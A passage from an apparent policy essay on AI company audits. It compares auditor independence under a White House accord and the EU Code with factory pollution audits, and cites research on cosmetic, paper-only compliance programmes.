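The researchers introduced the random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Paying auditors centrally without rechecking their work might achieve less.

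Companies that signed the White House accord will choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories did under the old system. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to accept a narrow task, describe a serious flaw as an "area for improvement", or trust the company's summary instead of reading the logs. Honest reports on the factories went to a regulator that could punish the factories. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so even an accurate report may never reach anyone outside the company who could act on it.

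Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such AI audits, and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited auditors. Still, the criticism is correct about what the accord omits, and the Gujarat experiment gives independent reason to take it seriously. The EU Code does define an independent evaluator, as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but it doesn't specify when an ordinary fee becomes financial dependence.

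The comparison with factories has limits. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat a pollution measurement and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether an AI company's controls work. Few people are qualified to audit these controls, and companies have good reason to worry about giving a randomly assigned auditor access to their most valuable secrets. On the other hand, AI audits attract far more public attention than audits of Indian dye factories, so approving a product that later causes a disaster could ruin an auditor's reputation.

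The companies could still copy much of the design. They could pay equal fees into a common fund and let an outside body assign auditors from a list of firms that have passed security checks. A second firm could redo a randomly chosen part of each audit. If that is too ambitious for January, the board committee could at least choose the auditor and set the fee, as audit committees of publicly traded American companies must do for financial auditors. Auditors who work for free would avoid the conflict of interest that fees create, but they may still need the company's goodwill for future access.

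### When companies comply only on paper

Outside rules can also produce structures that exist mainly to satisfy the rules. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, notes that many American laws reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Courts and regulators can check whether a company has a code of conduct or a training course much more easily than whether either prevents misconduct. A company can therefore reduce its liability with a cheap programme that changes nothing. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes deter misconduct, and some evidence that they serve largely to make companies look compliant.

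*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) examined 108 large companies and found that ethics programmes did not reduce violations of workplace safety law. It also found some support for the idea that companies use these programmes to deflect blame. But companies with more dangerous work may build larger programmes, which would hide any benefit. General ethics training is also an indirect way to prevent safety violations such as removing the guard on a machine.

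AI companies could easily produce this kind of compliance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. It can save a careful company weeks of work, but a careless one could copy most of it, name a risk officer and change nothing else. A regulator who read only the document might not be able to tell the two companies apart. Similar compliance on paper may explain why studies found little benefit from Ontario's surgical checklists or from the risk officers that American law required at banks.

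Other studies found that rules about internal management can have real effects. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied state laws that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans. In data on about 31,000 American factories, those subject to the laws still reduced their toxic releases more than the others did. Planning may have led managers to notice waste that was cheap to eliminate. The benefit appeared to fade after about six years, perhaps because the easy savings had run out. SB 53 also lets companies write their own plans, but the measures in those plans may be much less profitable than wasting fewer chemicals.

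Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories subject to air pollution law between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Those factories were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment. Regular inspection therefore seems to support self-regulation.

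Factories with poor compliance records were the least likely to keep their commitments. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary auditing will work best at companies that already test their products carefully. A regulator with only a few dozen staff might do better to shift time from those companies to ones like xAI, which has failed to keep a published commitment.
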